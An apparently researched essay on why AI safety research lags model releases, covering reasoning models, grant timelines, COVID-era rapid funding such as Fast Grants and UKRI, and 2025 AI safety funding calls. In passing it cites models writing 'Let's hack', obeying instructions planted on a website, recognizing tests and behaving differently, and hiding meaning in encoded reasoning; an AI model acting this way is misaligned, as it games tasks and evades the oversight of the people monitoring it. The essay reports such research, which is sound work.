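# How much timing matters for AI safety research relative to capability releases

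## What it means for safety research to be early or late

AI companies decide when to release a new model, while the timing of research on its risks depends on grants, access to the model and how long reviewers take. By the time researchers have an answer, the company may have replaced the model, or a government may have written its rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, calls the policymaker's side of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks builds up slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

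Safety research is work that finds, measures or reduces the ways AI systems can cause harm. It is early or late relative to a capability release, the date a new model or ability comes into use. There are usually two such dates, because a developer's staff use a model before the public does. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 but withheld it from the public, citing the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. It gave some companies access to scan critical software for flaws. The public got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, in June. An academic who had to wait for the public model started about two months behind those companies, and further behind Anthropic.

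The same finding can be in time for one decision about a model and too late for another, so the release date alone does not determine whether a study is late. Each decision has a decision window, the period in which a finding can still change that decision without undue difficulty or expense. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers tested new models before release, could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, and added safeguards. Those tests fell inside the window. If the same result had come a month after release, a company running the model on its own servers could still have added the safeguards. A company that had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could have done little, because nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded.

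Rigor here means the features of a study that make its conclusion likely to be right, such as adequate samples, controls, valid measures, and checking by others. Most of these take time.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models make a good test case because they have a clear starting date and spread fast. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, instead of answering straight away as an ordinary language model does. Asked whether 391 is a prime number, it might write: "It's odd. The digits add up to 13, so 3 doesn't divide it. It doesn't end in 0 or 5. 7 × 55 = 385, no. 11 × 35 = 385, no. 13 × 30 = 390, no. 17 × 23 = 391, yes." It would then answer that 391 is not prime.

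Inference-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. A reasoning model uses more of it when it writes a longer chain of thought. Bengio and colleagues credit this technique with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

The written steps contribute to a model's reasoning because of how the model is built. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information up through a stack of layers each time they produce a word. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only as written text, which becomes part of the input for the next word. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any long enough series of dependent steps must at some point go through the chain of thought, which it compares to working memory.

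Safety researchers are interested in a model's chain of thought because it can contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers. The usual training method rewards a correct final answer without rewarding or penalizing the steps before it. Korbak and colleagues quote lines such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" from models that were misbehaving or had been tricked. Such lines have led to research specifically on monitorability, which is how well a reader of the chain can predict or detect what the model does.

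OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. On Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, the best models have since gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

### From a release to a usable finding

Somebody first has to notice that a new model raises a new question. There is no good measurement of how long this takes, largely because papers seldom record when their authors had the idea. One rough indication is the first International AI Safety Report, which came out in January 2025, four months after o1-preview. Its writers regarded reasoning models as a recent development with uncertain implications. They later added interim updates between the yearly editions, explaining in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster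 than our annual report can track* that a single annual report could not keep up with the field.

The next stage is funding, which is much better documented, at least in medicine. *Rapid, responsive, relevant (R3) research* (Riley, Glasgow and colleagues, 2013) reported that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) took 9 to 11 months from application to funding. An applicant who had to revise and resubmit could wait two years. *Timelines & Due Dates*, a newer guide from the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases (NIAID), gives 8 to 20 months from deadline to award, even for applications that succeed on the first try.

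Much of this time is spent waiting for committees. The institute's full advisory council meets about seven months after the deadline, though some applications qualify for an expedited review at five months, according to NIAID's *Timeline for Assignment, Review, and Council*. After the council meets, officials still have to work out how much money is left, check for conflicts of interest and balance new grants against old ones, according to NIH's *Why Does It Take Time After Advisory Council* (2026). Unsuccessful applicants generally get an automated notice around 14 months after the council date, or about 21 months after this institute's deadline. A lapse in appropriations can lengthen the wait, as in October and November 2025, when one held up new grants and NIH (2026) recorded a dip in awards.

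NIH is not a typical funder of AI safety work, and private donors can decide faster. Its figures show how long careful public funding ordinarily takes, but such funding can move considerably faster. Riley and colleagues note that during the SARS outbreak, Canada's health research agency received 18 applications within two weeks and approved four of them within 10 days of submission. Fast Grants tried similarly fast funding during the COVID-19 pandemic.

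Once funded, a researcher needs access to the model, and how long that takes depends on the kind of study. Anyone can query a publicly released model on the first day. Researchers outside the company that made it generally need its weights to study its inner workings or see how retraining changes it, and the leading American developers don't release the weights of their best models. Outside researchers can instead wait for an open-weight model of similar ability, which Epoch AI estimates has taken four months on average in 2026. But results about the open model's inner workings may not hold for the closed one.

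*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) provides the most useful numbers on how long a study and the checking that follows take. It covers 1,845 published evaluations of language models from 2023 to November 2026, and counts the days since the release of the newest model each one tested. For the 545 journal articles with usable dates, the journal received the manuscript a median of 299 days after the model's release, and publication took another 137 days. Articles that first appeared as preprints, which authors post online without waiting for review, were posted a median of 218 days after the model's release.

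The 299 days already include any time those authors spent waiting for money and access, so those waits can't be added on top. Many NIH applicants wait more than ten months for the money alone, so many of these authors probably worked with funds they already had. A team that has to win a new grant first would take longer. The 299 days also slightly understate how long studies take, because the count restarts when authors add a newer model to a half-finished study. The sample leans toward medicine and includes few studies of the risks that most concern safety researchers.

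In Gabashvili's data, the median age of the model at submission or posting was 275 days for complex evaluations and 265.5 days for basic ones. The small gap is surprising, because one would expect complex studies to take much longer. The complexity labels were provisional and the data are noisy, so this null result does not prove that complexity adds no time. Still, the difficulty of the evaluation does not obviously explain the months of delay.

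Some of the apparent delay comes from the choice of which models to test. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models tested in language model evaluation papers with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper used a model 10.45 points behind on Epoch's index, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. Some papers tested a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family was already on sale. The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. In the 746 papers that did give a date and whose models had a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Only about a fifth of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on, and without that information even a prompt result is of little use to readers.

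Gabashvili found that among journal articles published after a newer model had replaced the one they tested, 80.6 percent reached the journal after the replacement. Peer review takes 137 days, which is a long time in this field, but even an instant review would not have let those articles appear before the newer model.

The last step is adoption, when someone with the power to decide acts on the finding. The best-known figure again comes from medicine. Riley and colleagues cite an estimate of about 17 years from concept to practice, for the 14 percent of evidence that is ever adopted. That is a poor guide to AI companies, which can change a product much faster than hospitals change their habits. The pace of governments is harder to estimate. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which is meant to inform them, drew on evidence published before December 2025, so a study that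 just missed the cutoff had to wait for an update or the next edition.

### How quickly new models arrive

The interval between releases is short compared with these delays. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, counted 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI between the start of 2026 and September 22, or one every 19 days. Anthropic's average interval fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second. Across these two companies and the main Chinese developers, a new flagship appeared about every six days.

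Counts like these depend on what one calls a flagship, and they mix several product lines. Within a single line the pace is slower. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, Opus 5 on July 24 and Opus 5.5 on September 22, about two months apart. Tunguz, a venture investor, instead measured the time between large jumps in the best available score on a composite index and found a median of about three and a half months. He saw no upward trend in the number of releases after November 2025, but his data appear to stop around May 2026, before the busy late summer. In the first week of September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models within three days. According to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said then that everyone was speeding up and attributed part of the rush to people returning from their summer holidays.

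*Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reported data from the web-hosting company Vercel in which AI models had a half-life in use of six weeks. Most traffic went to models less than two months old.

As a result, nearly all published research concerns a model that already has a successor. In Gabashvili's sample, among publications whose models had an identifiable successor, the successor was already out at publication for 68.9 percent in 2023 and 97 percent in 2026. In medicine, where trials are slow, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) put the average lag between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's publication at about six quarters by mid-2026. The lag would have reached nearly eleven quarters if researchers had kept to the mix of model families they were studying in 2023.

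If a researcher had recognized the significance of o1-preview the day it came out in September 2024 and applied for funding that same week, the money would have arrived between May 2025 and May 2026, based on the institute's figures, and the study would have begun only after that. By May 2025, OpenAI had released the full o1 and then o3, and Google DeepMind had released Gemini 2.5 Pro. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 was out and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

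How much that delay mattered depends on which decisions were still open when the result came in, and on whether the result would have changed any of them. A newer model does not make an old finding false, and Gringras and Salahshoor warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". The researcher's result would still have been worth having in 2026 if it held for every later reasoning model, but worth very little by then if it bore only on whether and how to release o1-preview.

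To shorten the wait, researchers and funders can skip a round of review, test fewer cases, or post a result before anyone else has checked it, but each of these may let an error through. Riley and colleagues, who wanted medical research to move much faster, expected skeptics to worry about its rigor, but believed their own proposals could preserve it.

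## What rapid-response funding achieved in the COVID-19 pandemic

Research funders in many countries released more than $7 billion for work on COVID-19 in the first nine months of 2020. Part of it was rapid-response funding, meaning grants designed to reach researchers in days or weeks because the question is urgent. Funders had made emergency grants during the Ebola and Zika outbreaks, but mainly to specialists in a few medical fields. This time they also wanted fast answers from engineers, economists and psychologists.

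The COVID-19 pandemic produced more evidence about fast funding than any other test of it. Funders with different habits changed their procedures within months of one another, and several then published accounts of what happened. The pandemic was also a fairly easy test, because hardly anyone doubted that the research was urgent, and governments were waiting for the results. Fast grants might achieve less for a less obvious problem.

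### Where funders saved time

Funders began saving time before anyone had applied. On January 23, 2020, Robin Shattock, who led an infection and immunity group at Imperial College London, emailed the UK's Medical Research Council (MRC) to ask for money to develop a vaccine. The MRC and the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) opened a joint call for proposals twelve days later, on February 4. The announcement had to wait until then so that it would not distract from Brexit Day, January 31. Chinnery, Pearce and colleagues (2021) explain in *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding* that the MRC, where they worked, could adapt a procedure it had developed for Ebola and Zika.

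The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Japan Science and Technology Agency also had emergency programs ready. The NSF's program, RAPID, had influenced the design of the Japanese one. Funders without such a program lost time designing one.

Most funders shortened the application. The NSF and the DFG, Germany's research foundation, cut theirs to five pages, and in one program the DFG stopped asking about applicants' track records. ZonMw, the Dutch health research funder, gave applicants two weeks to prepare instead of two to three months.

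Some funders also replaced the single deadline with a rolling call, considering applications as they arrived instead of holding them until all were in and a panel could meet. The MRC and NIHR ran a rolling call from the end of March to the end of June 2020. Panels met weekly, and the target was 10 days from submission to decision. The funders received about 650 applications and made 52 awards, worth about £46 million.

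The Dutch research council, NWO, went further with a call for small data-collection projects. It opened the call on a Friday and funded acceptable applications in order of arrival. By the following Tuesday, it had received enough of them to use up the budget. Staff checked only that a project was relevant, urgent and feasible and that the team had the expertise. This rule is very fast, but a funder that uses it can't compare early applications with better ones that might have arrived later.

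Funders could save the most time on peer review. ZonMw asked its reviewers to answer in a few days instead of two to three weeks, and most did. Taiwan's science ministry screened short pre-applications so that fewer and better ones went to full review. For some small grants, funders let their own staff decide without outside reviewers, as the NSF did for RAPID grants of up to $200,000 and NWO did for data projects of up to €50,000. *Impact evaluation of UKRI's R&I funding response to COVID-19* (Kolarz, Rosemberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that funders who skipped peer review monitored the projects and concluded that they had not supported poor science. This is reassuring, although these funders were judging their own decisions.

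The fastest funding came from grants that researchers already held. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes the MRC and the other UK research councils, let grant holders redirect existing projects to COVID-19. Changing a grant's aims usually takes a long time, but UKRI cut the process to a few days or weeks, and 376 projects switched.

### Fast Grants

In the United States, some leading virologists spent the spring of 2020 waiting to hear whether they could redirect their grants in this way. This prompted the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, to start their own fund. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023), the idea came out of a five-minute call. They launched Fast Grants with the bioengineer Patrick Hsu about 10 days later.

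The three founders describe the scheme in *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The application form took less than 30 minutes, and the founders promised a decision within 48 hours and the money a few days after that. Applicants had to run their own lab or research program and already be working on COVID-19. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*, they could ask for $10,000 to $500,000 if the work could help with the pandemic within six months. Recipients had to post their results as preprints and send a one-paragraph update every month.

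About 4,000 serious applications arrived in the first week. By the end of 2020 the founders had raised over $50 million from donors and made more than 260 grants. They kept to 48 hours in the first round, but later rounds took up to two weeks, often because reviewers wanted to look more closely at earlier results.

Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, handled more than 6,000 applications. The founders estimate that each reviewer worked 20 to 40 hours, or at most about eight minutes of combined reviewing time per application. The reviewers must have dismissed most applications very quickly. At least three people reviewed every application that won money, but enthusiasm from one or two of them was enough. The founders write that they did not try to "optimize for perfection or fairness", and they doubt that more reviewing time would have changed many decisions.

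Grant money funded a team at Yale that showed a saliva test, SalivaDirect, could work as well as the deep nasal swab, which required trained staff and scarce supplies. Other grants went to labs that sequenced virus samples to track new variants. The founders say these grants helped raise US surveillance sequencing roughly sixfold around the start of 2021.

Fast Grants had less success with drug trials. It funded a number of them in the United States, but very few took place, typically because university ethics boards and other internal committees were slow to approve them. These projects avoided the usual wait for funding but then waited just as long for approval.

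### Whether the work would have happened anyway

The founders later surveyed their grantees. Of those who responded, 32 percent said the grant had sped up their work by "a few months", and the founders reported that 64 percent said the work would not have happened without it. *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021), a news story in Nature, reports the second figure as 67 percent and the number of respondents as 80. The difference amounts to about two or three people, and neither source explains it.

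These answers are guesses about the grants' counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it. Grantees know whether they had other money when they applied, and the founders were surprised how many at top universities had little or none. But those who got the money in April 2020 don't know what other funding they would have found by July if they had kept looking. Grantees also have some reason to answer generously, because the funder backed them and might do so again.

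Moreover, most grantees did not answer the survey. The 80 who did represent roughly three in ten of the more than 260 grants. The share of all projects that depended on the grant could therefore be anywhere from about 20 percent, if every project outside the survey would have gone ahead anyway, to almost 90 percent, if none would have. The true share is probably well inside that range, but we can't tell where from the survey.

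A comparison group would have given a better estimate of the grants' effect. Fast Grants turned away more than 5,000 applications, some of which must have only just missed. The founders could have asked these applicants a year later whether their projects had gone ahead without the grant and, if so, how much later. Choosing among the borderline applications by lottery would have been better still, because the funded and unfunded groups would then have differed only by chance.

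Some strong labs were short of funds in the first months of the pandemic, when speed mattered most, and not all the evidence for this depends on grantees' guesses. In May 2020 the press office of the University of California, Berkeley reported that the university's researchers had sent NIH many COVID-19 proposals since the pandemic began and that the agency had funded none. The SalivaDirect team could not get timely money from Yale's own School of Public Health.

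The founders of Fast Grants thought it quite possible that most grantees would have raised the money eventually. Their best judgment was that the program had brought some important work forward by perhaps six months but had not changed when vaccines arrived. This estimate is more modest than the survey result and easier to believe, though six months was still a long time in 2020.

### The UK evaluation

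UKRI spent far more than Fast Grants, and its results have been studied much more closely. Its COVID-19 response comprised 1,194 awards worth £501 million, including the 376 existing projects that switched. UKRI hired the consultancy Technopolis to evaluate the program, and Kolarz and colleagues carried out the evaluation from January to August 2022. They surveyed 692 lead researchers, of whom 320 (46.2 percent) replied. They also interviewed 27 grant holders and 15 outside experts, including government chief scientific advisers, analyzed publications and citations, wrote case studies, and reviewed six foreign funders.

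Among grant holders who could compare, 70 percent said they had produced results faster than on earlier awards (44 percent significantly, 26 percent slightly), while 16 percent said they had been slower. Kolarz and colleagues had no records of how long UKRI projects normally take, so these figures depend on researchers' memories. The figures are still impressive, since about three quarters of respondents said national COVID-19 restrictions had hindered their work.

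It is less clear how much of the extra speed came from the funding process. UKRI had asked for projects that would deliver within 18 months, and researchers wanted to help in a disaster. Several foreign funders thought that tight time limits and obvious urgency together kept projects moving. A fast grant for a topic without obvious urgency would have only the time limit to keep it moving.

Around 90 percent of awards had at least one reported output meant to help with COVID-19 or its consequences, but this standard was easy to meet because outputs ranged from new treatments to communication materials. Use by governments is stronger evidence. Policy documents cited 12.85 percent of the papers from UKRI's COVID-19 response, compared with 0.22 percent of UKRI-funded papers from 2017 to mid-2019, and the average time to such a citation fell from 228 days to 77. Much of that difference must come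 from demand, since governments in 2020 badly wanted COVID-19 research from any source. Comparing only COVID-19 papers partly avoids this problem. Papers from the UKRI response averaged 69 citations from other publications, while all UK-funded COVID-19 papers averaged 25, though UKRI may have picked teams whose papers would have done well anyway.

Even this emergency funding was too slow for many recipients. A quarter of respondents (78 of 306) said the wait for a decision, or for the award to start, was a major barrier to their results, and another 34 percent called it a minor one. UKRI aimed to decide on applications to its main open call within two to six weeks but did not always meet that target. Part of the delay came from the Treasury, which had to review the case for moving money from elsewhere in UKRI's budget.

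The evaluation also estimates value for money, starting from a figure of over £1.7 trillion for the benefits of reopening the economy and schools sooner. If UKRI's research deserved 1 percent of the credit, it was worth £17 billion. At 0.1 percent, it was still worth about five times the roughly £350 million that UKRI spent on new awards. These estimates are uncertain because Kolarz and colleagues chose the percentages as illustrations, and nobody has measured the real share. The case studies provide more solid evidence. In one, engineers studied how exhaled air moved inside London buses, and the operator fitted 1,200 buses with new ventilation that cut the driver's exposure.

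The most important finding for other fields is that researchers drew on resources that predated the pandemic. When Kolarz and colleagues asked researchers what had helped them deliver quickly, 83 percent pointed to partnerships or networks they already had. About half had used existing research facilities, and 45 percent had built on earlier grants. Almost all the awards in the five main case studies had benefited from past UKRI investment.

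The Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine is the clearest example. According to Chinnery and colleagues, Sarah Gilbert's team at Oxford received £2.6 million from the rapid call in March 2020, and regulators approved the vaccine that December. But the team had already used the same technique to develop a vaccine against MERS, a related coronavirus, and had tested it in people. The UK had begun funding that work in 2016, and it drew on some 20 years of earlier research. The grant sped up the last stage of a long project, and it would have achieved much less in a country without such a team.

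### Fast grants in ordinary times

Funders also make quick decisions outside emergencies. From 1990 to 2006 the NSF ran a program called Small Grants for Exploratory Research, which encouraged NSF staff to fund risky ideas that might not get through ordinary peer review. The research company SRI International evaluated the program for the NSF, and Wagner and Alexander published the results in *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (2013). The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, reports that the program made nearly 5,000 grants averaging about $54,000, and quotes the paper as linking transformative results to "more than 10% of projects".

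At face value, that is around 500 transformative results for roughly $270 million, or about half a million dollars each. The cost per result is higher if larger, later grants deserve part of the credit. It is also hard to judge how good one in ten is without the same figure for the NSF's ordinary grants. Good Science Project's *A Decade of Small, Fast Grants at the NSF* praises the result but does not give that figure. Because the program existed to take risks, its record is better evidence for light review by informed staff than for speed itself.

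In 2009, the NSF replaced its Small Grants for Exploratory Research program with two programs, RAPID for urgent work and EAGER for exploratory work. The NSF's director urged staff to spend up to 5 percent of their budgets on the new programs, but according to Good Science Project, spending never came close to that level. Even in 2020, when RAPID made over 1,000 COVID-19 awards, the two programs together made up less than 3 percent of the agency's budget.

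An Australian scheme achieved a moderate increase in speed. In 2012 and 2013, a research center in Queensland offered grants of up to AU$80,000 for improving health services. Barnett, Herbert and colleagues, who ran the scheme, describe it in *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* (2015). Applicants wrote no more than 1,200 words. Two committee members read each proposal, for an average of 36 minutes, and the committee interviewed the best applicants for 20 minutes. All applicants had an answer within eight weeks of the deadline. Of the 228 eligible proposals, 21 won funding.

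The Queensland scheme mainly saved applicants time. They spent 7 days on a proposal, compared with 34 days for a major grant from Australia's national health research council. Including failed proposals, applicants to the Queensland scheme spent about 76 days for each grant awarded. The national council funded 13.8 percent of health services proposals in 2013, which implies nearly 250 days per grant. National grants were larger, though, so the time spent per dollar awarded may not have differed as much.

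Unsuccessful applicants in Queensland also got written comments and could reapply, and about a third of the 2013 proposals were second attempts. Feedback and resubmission are harder to offer on a 48-hour schedule. The study was observational and had no comparison group, and Barnett and colleagues tracked the process rather than the resulting research, so their data can't show whether the short form led to better or worse choices of projects than a long one would have.

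### What speed cost the funders

Some rapid-response calls drew weak applications. Chinnery and colleagues write that the simpler process for the UK rolling call may have encouraged poorer submissions, and that some researchers tried to "shoe-horn" existing work into it. The panels funded only about one application in ten, and lack of money was not the reason. The DFG also found that the applications it received were poorer than usual. ZonMw had to change the plans of some projects after funding them because applicants had missed problems in their hurry.

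Yet the founders of Fast Grants, which had the shortest application form, were pleasantly surprised by the quality of their applicants. The most likely reason is that they accepted applications only from lab heads who were already working on COVID-19. Much of the screening that would be done with a long form had happened before anyone applied.

Short forms also left out information that some DFG reviewers wanted. These reviewers looked for it elsewhere, but only for some applicants. This was unfair to the others and took up some of the time the short forms had saved.

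The speed also put a strain on staff. Many at UKRI described burnout and exhaustion. The team behind the rolling call worked from home toward a 10-day target while looking after families and doing their other jobs. Funders in several countries said they could keep up such a pace only for a short time. Japan and Taiwan, which had been through earlier emergencies and had less COVID-19 at the time, launched their programs with less strain.

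Short deadlines also favor researchers with more free time. Researchers in the Netherlands complained that colleagues with children or other care duties could not respond to NWO's calls as quickly as others. Under a first-come, first-served rule, those colleagues could lose a grant by applying a few days later, however good their idea was. LSE's *Short notice research funding calls are bad for researchers and research* (2021) suggests that funders announce the topic and rough timing of a call well in advance, even before they have settled the rules. They could also ask for a short outline first and invite full applications only from the most promising. Advance notice would help less in an unforeseen emergency, though a funder can still publish the procedure ahead of time.

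Most researchers felt the grants were too short. In the UK survey, 78 percent said the permitted length had made it harder to achieve what they intended, and 43 percent called this a major problem. The length of a grant may also change how people work. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered a representative sample of academic researchers hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms. The researchers cared less about speed when the grant was longer or larger. Myers and Tham infer that much of the racing in science is a race for resources. People may not behave in a real lab as they say they would in a survey. But if the result holds, a funder who offers only short, small grants will get hurried work even on questions that aren't urgent.

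### Whether fast funding should become the norm

After Fast Grants, some people wanted quick, simple applications to become the usual way of funding science. Holmes and Rubin (2022), in *Not so fast with fast funding*, accept that Fast Grants worked as a pandemic response. But they argue that adopting the model widely would seriously harm transparency and equity, and would be unlikely to bring the promised gains in creativity and efficiency.

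Fast Grants' record supports the worry about equity. The founders had expected the best universities to have plenty of money and hoped to find good work elsewhere. Instead, a large share of the grants went to the top twenty institutions, although reviewers did not formally score reputation. The founders took this as a sign that even top labs were short of money. The same result would also be expected if reviewers, with only a few minutes per application, favored famous names because they were the quickest thing to recognize.

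Holmes and Rubin also have a good case on creativity. The founders cite their survey of grantees, in which 78 percent said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints, and 81 percent said they would become more ambitious. But that question was about freedom, not speed. In Myers and Tham's experiment, longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. A scheme could decide on applications in two days and still give researchers five years of freedom, but the pandemic schemes mostly paid for short projects with a narrow purpose.

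Their doubt about efficiency is less convincing. More than half of Fast Grants recipients said they spent over a quarter of their time on grant applications, and the Queensland scheme cut the work of applying by most of a month. The time saved would be wasted if short forms led funders to choose much worse projects. No study described here has tested that directly, and Shahar Avin, a philosopher at Cambridge, raised the same question in the Nature story. Donna Ginther, an economist at the University of Kansas, pointed out in the same story that public funders tolerate less failure because they spend taxpayers' money.

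The year before Holmes and Rubin wrote, the founders had already said that they did not think a 48-hour decision was best in all circumstances. They objected to the dominance of one slow model and wanted several kinds of funding to exist side by side. In Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*, Cowen claimed that funders can be better and faster "in times of emergency". Others have asked for permanent programs, but on a limited scale. Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health* proposes that NIH speed up one existing type of grant or let its institutes set up new, faster programs alongside the rest.

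The two sides disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Holmes and Rubin oppose making fast funding the standard, but the NSF's quick programs make up less than 3 percent of its budget. A funder could expand such programs several times over and still make most of its grants slowly.

After its experience with the rolling call, the MRC kept an "agile" panel that meets every six weeks, while its ordinary panels meet three times a year. Outside experts still review each proposal in writing.

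## Rapid funding for AI safety research

In early 2025, about six months after OpenAI released the first reasoning models, several funders of AI safety research set out to award grants faster. They used some of the methods that had saved time in the pandemic, such as very short first applications. Their larger programs still took months to award money, whereas Fast Grants had taken days.

### The Schmidt Sciences call

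Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, devoted an entire funding call to reasoning models. It was new to the field, having announced its AI safety program's first 27 projects only that February in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025).

The next call, Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), opened on March 13. Applicants had until April 30 to describe, in at most 500 words, the most critical safety problem or opportunity created by inference-time compute and how they would address it. Schmidt Sciences planned to invite the best applicants to send full proposals in May. Winners could receive up to $500,000 for 12 to 18 months of work, which the funder hoped would begin in the third quarter of 2025.

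Applying for Schmidt Sciences' funding took little time, but the terms favored people who were already prepared. The funder wanted "teams that can start quickly", according to *Schmidt Sciences Technical AI Safety RFP on Inference-Time Compute* (Gajarawala, 2025). Finalists could describe their existing staff and equipment, and their track record counted in the assessment. Schmidt Sciences also offered computing power through the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and credits for OpenAI's models.

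Even on this schedule, final results were due 22 to 30 months after the release of o1-preview. The call opened six months after the release, and work was due to start 10 to 12 months after it. A 12-month project that began on July 1, 2025 would end in July 2026, and an 18-month project that began at the end of September would end in March 2027. Some projects should still be running in December 2026.

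Researchers can publish before a project ends. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists 20 projects on inference-time compute. If each received the maximum funding, the total would be $10 million. Five of the titles concern whether people can read or trust a model's chain of thought. The list does not link projects to papers, so matching them takes some guesswork.

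The surest match is *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, November 2025), which has almost the same title as one of the projects and credits Schmidt Sciences in its acknowledgments. The paper studies what a model does when a user's request conflicts with the standing instructions from the company that deployed it. Many attacks on AI systems work by creating such conflicts. The researchers trained models to think about which instruction takes priority before answering.

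The training data consisted of 7,192 harmless tasks, half of which contained a conflict. In one, the standing instructions required at least eight highlighted passages, and the user asked for no special formatting. A simple program could check whether the model had obeyed the right instruction. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, handled 46 percent of conflicts correctly with the best prompt and 63 percent after training. The model also became harder to trick into harmful answers, although none of the training tasks were about safety. On one set of disguised harmful requests, the success rate fell from 64 to 41 percent.

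This was a useful result, and it came 14 months after o1-preview, well ahead of the two-year mark. But it came only two to five months after funded work was due to start, so the team had probably begun earlier.

Two other papers match projects on the list by subject, and both came out before the planned start. One project is titled *Investigating Hawthorne Effects in Large Reasoning Models*. The Hawthorne effect is the tendency of people to behave differently when they know someone is watching. In May 2025, *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* examined the same question in three open-weight reasoning models. It looked for signs in the chain of thought that a model had recognized a test, then altered the model's internal activity to strengthen or suppress that recognition. The effect on behavior varied from model to model.

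The other paper, *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025), followed in June. Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. The paper counted a removal as failed if the sensitive facts still appeared in the chain of thought, even if the final answer omitted them. Researchers at Michigan State, Texas and Illinois received a Schmidt grant for work on the same problem, according to UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*.

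If the same teams wrote these papers, they had made substantial progress on their subjects before any Schmidt money was due. That would fit a call designed for teams that could start at once. It would also make the counterfactual effect of the grants harder to judge, because the teams had already produced papers without the money. The grants may have paid for follow-up studies that would otherwise have come later or not at all.

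Other researchers were also publishing on the call's questions. In July 2025, when the earliest Schmidt projects were due to begin, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) examined adversarial robustness, one of the call's suggested topics. It reported that smaller open models became more resistant to attack when they reasoned for longer, but less resistant if an attacker could access the intermediate steps.

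### Other programs

That spring, Open Philanthropy, a large funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, ran a bigger and broader call. Its *Request for Proposals* covers 21 research areas. One of the funder's favorites was encoded reasoning, in which a model's written steps mean something different from what they appear to mean.

Applicants first sent 300 words and could expect an answer within two weeks. The funder advised invited applicants to submit a full proposal within six weeks, and aimed to decide about two months after receiving it. A team that used the full six weeks would therefore wait about four months for a decision, followed by legal checks before payment. The funder expected to decide faster on some requests that covered only research expenses, such as fees for using a company's model.

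Few public records show whether it kept to this schedule. On September 2, 2025, Ohio State University announced that Huan Sun, one of its computer scientists, had won two grants through the call, according to a copy of the notice on Granted AI, a grants database. That was 20 weeks after the main deadline of April 15, which is consistent with the plan, though the date shows only when the university published the news.

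Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the funder's giving for technical AI safety more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, when it made more than 200 grants in the area. The letter credits the call with part of this growth but gives no separate total for the call. The funder also changed its approval process so the team could move faster, and its other teams were considering something similar.

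Open Philanthropy's grants have funded some research on reasoning models, though it is not always clear which funding call paid for it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, which appeared in April 2026, acknowledges the funder's support. As its title indicates, rewarding a model for correct answers does not guarantee that anyone can check its written steps or that those steps matter to the answer.

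In the same month, University of Maryland's *Sarah Wiegreffe Receives Grant to Stress-Test the Future of AI Transparency* (2026) announced a $270,000 grant to the computer scientist Sarah Wiegreffe. Her team will measure how much reasoning a model needs to write out as problems get harder, and how much of that reasoning a supervisor can lose before monitoring fails. Safety researchers often assume that dangerous tasks are too complex for a model to do without visible reasoning. Wiegreffe considers this plausible but says "we don't yet have strong empirical evidence" that it will hold for more capable models. The university announced the grant 19 months after the release of o1-preview, and the results will come later.

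The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads with other governments, companies and charities, took longer to decide. It launched in July 2025. Its staff shortlisted 101 proposals and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a board then assessed the full proposals. UK AISI announced the winners in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* before summer 2026.

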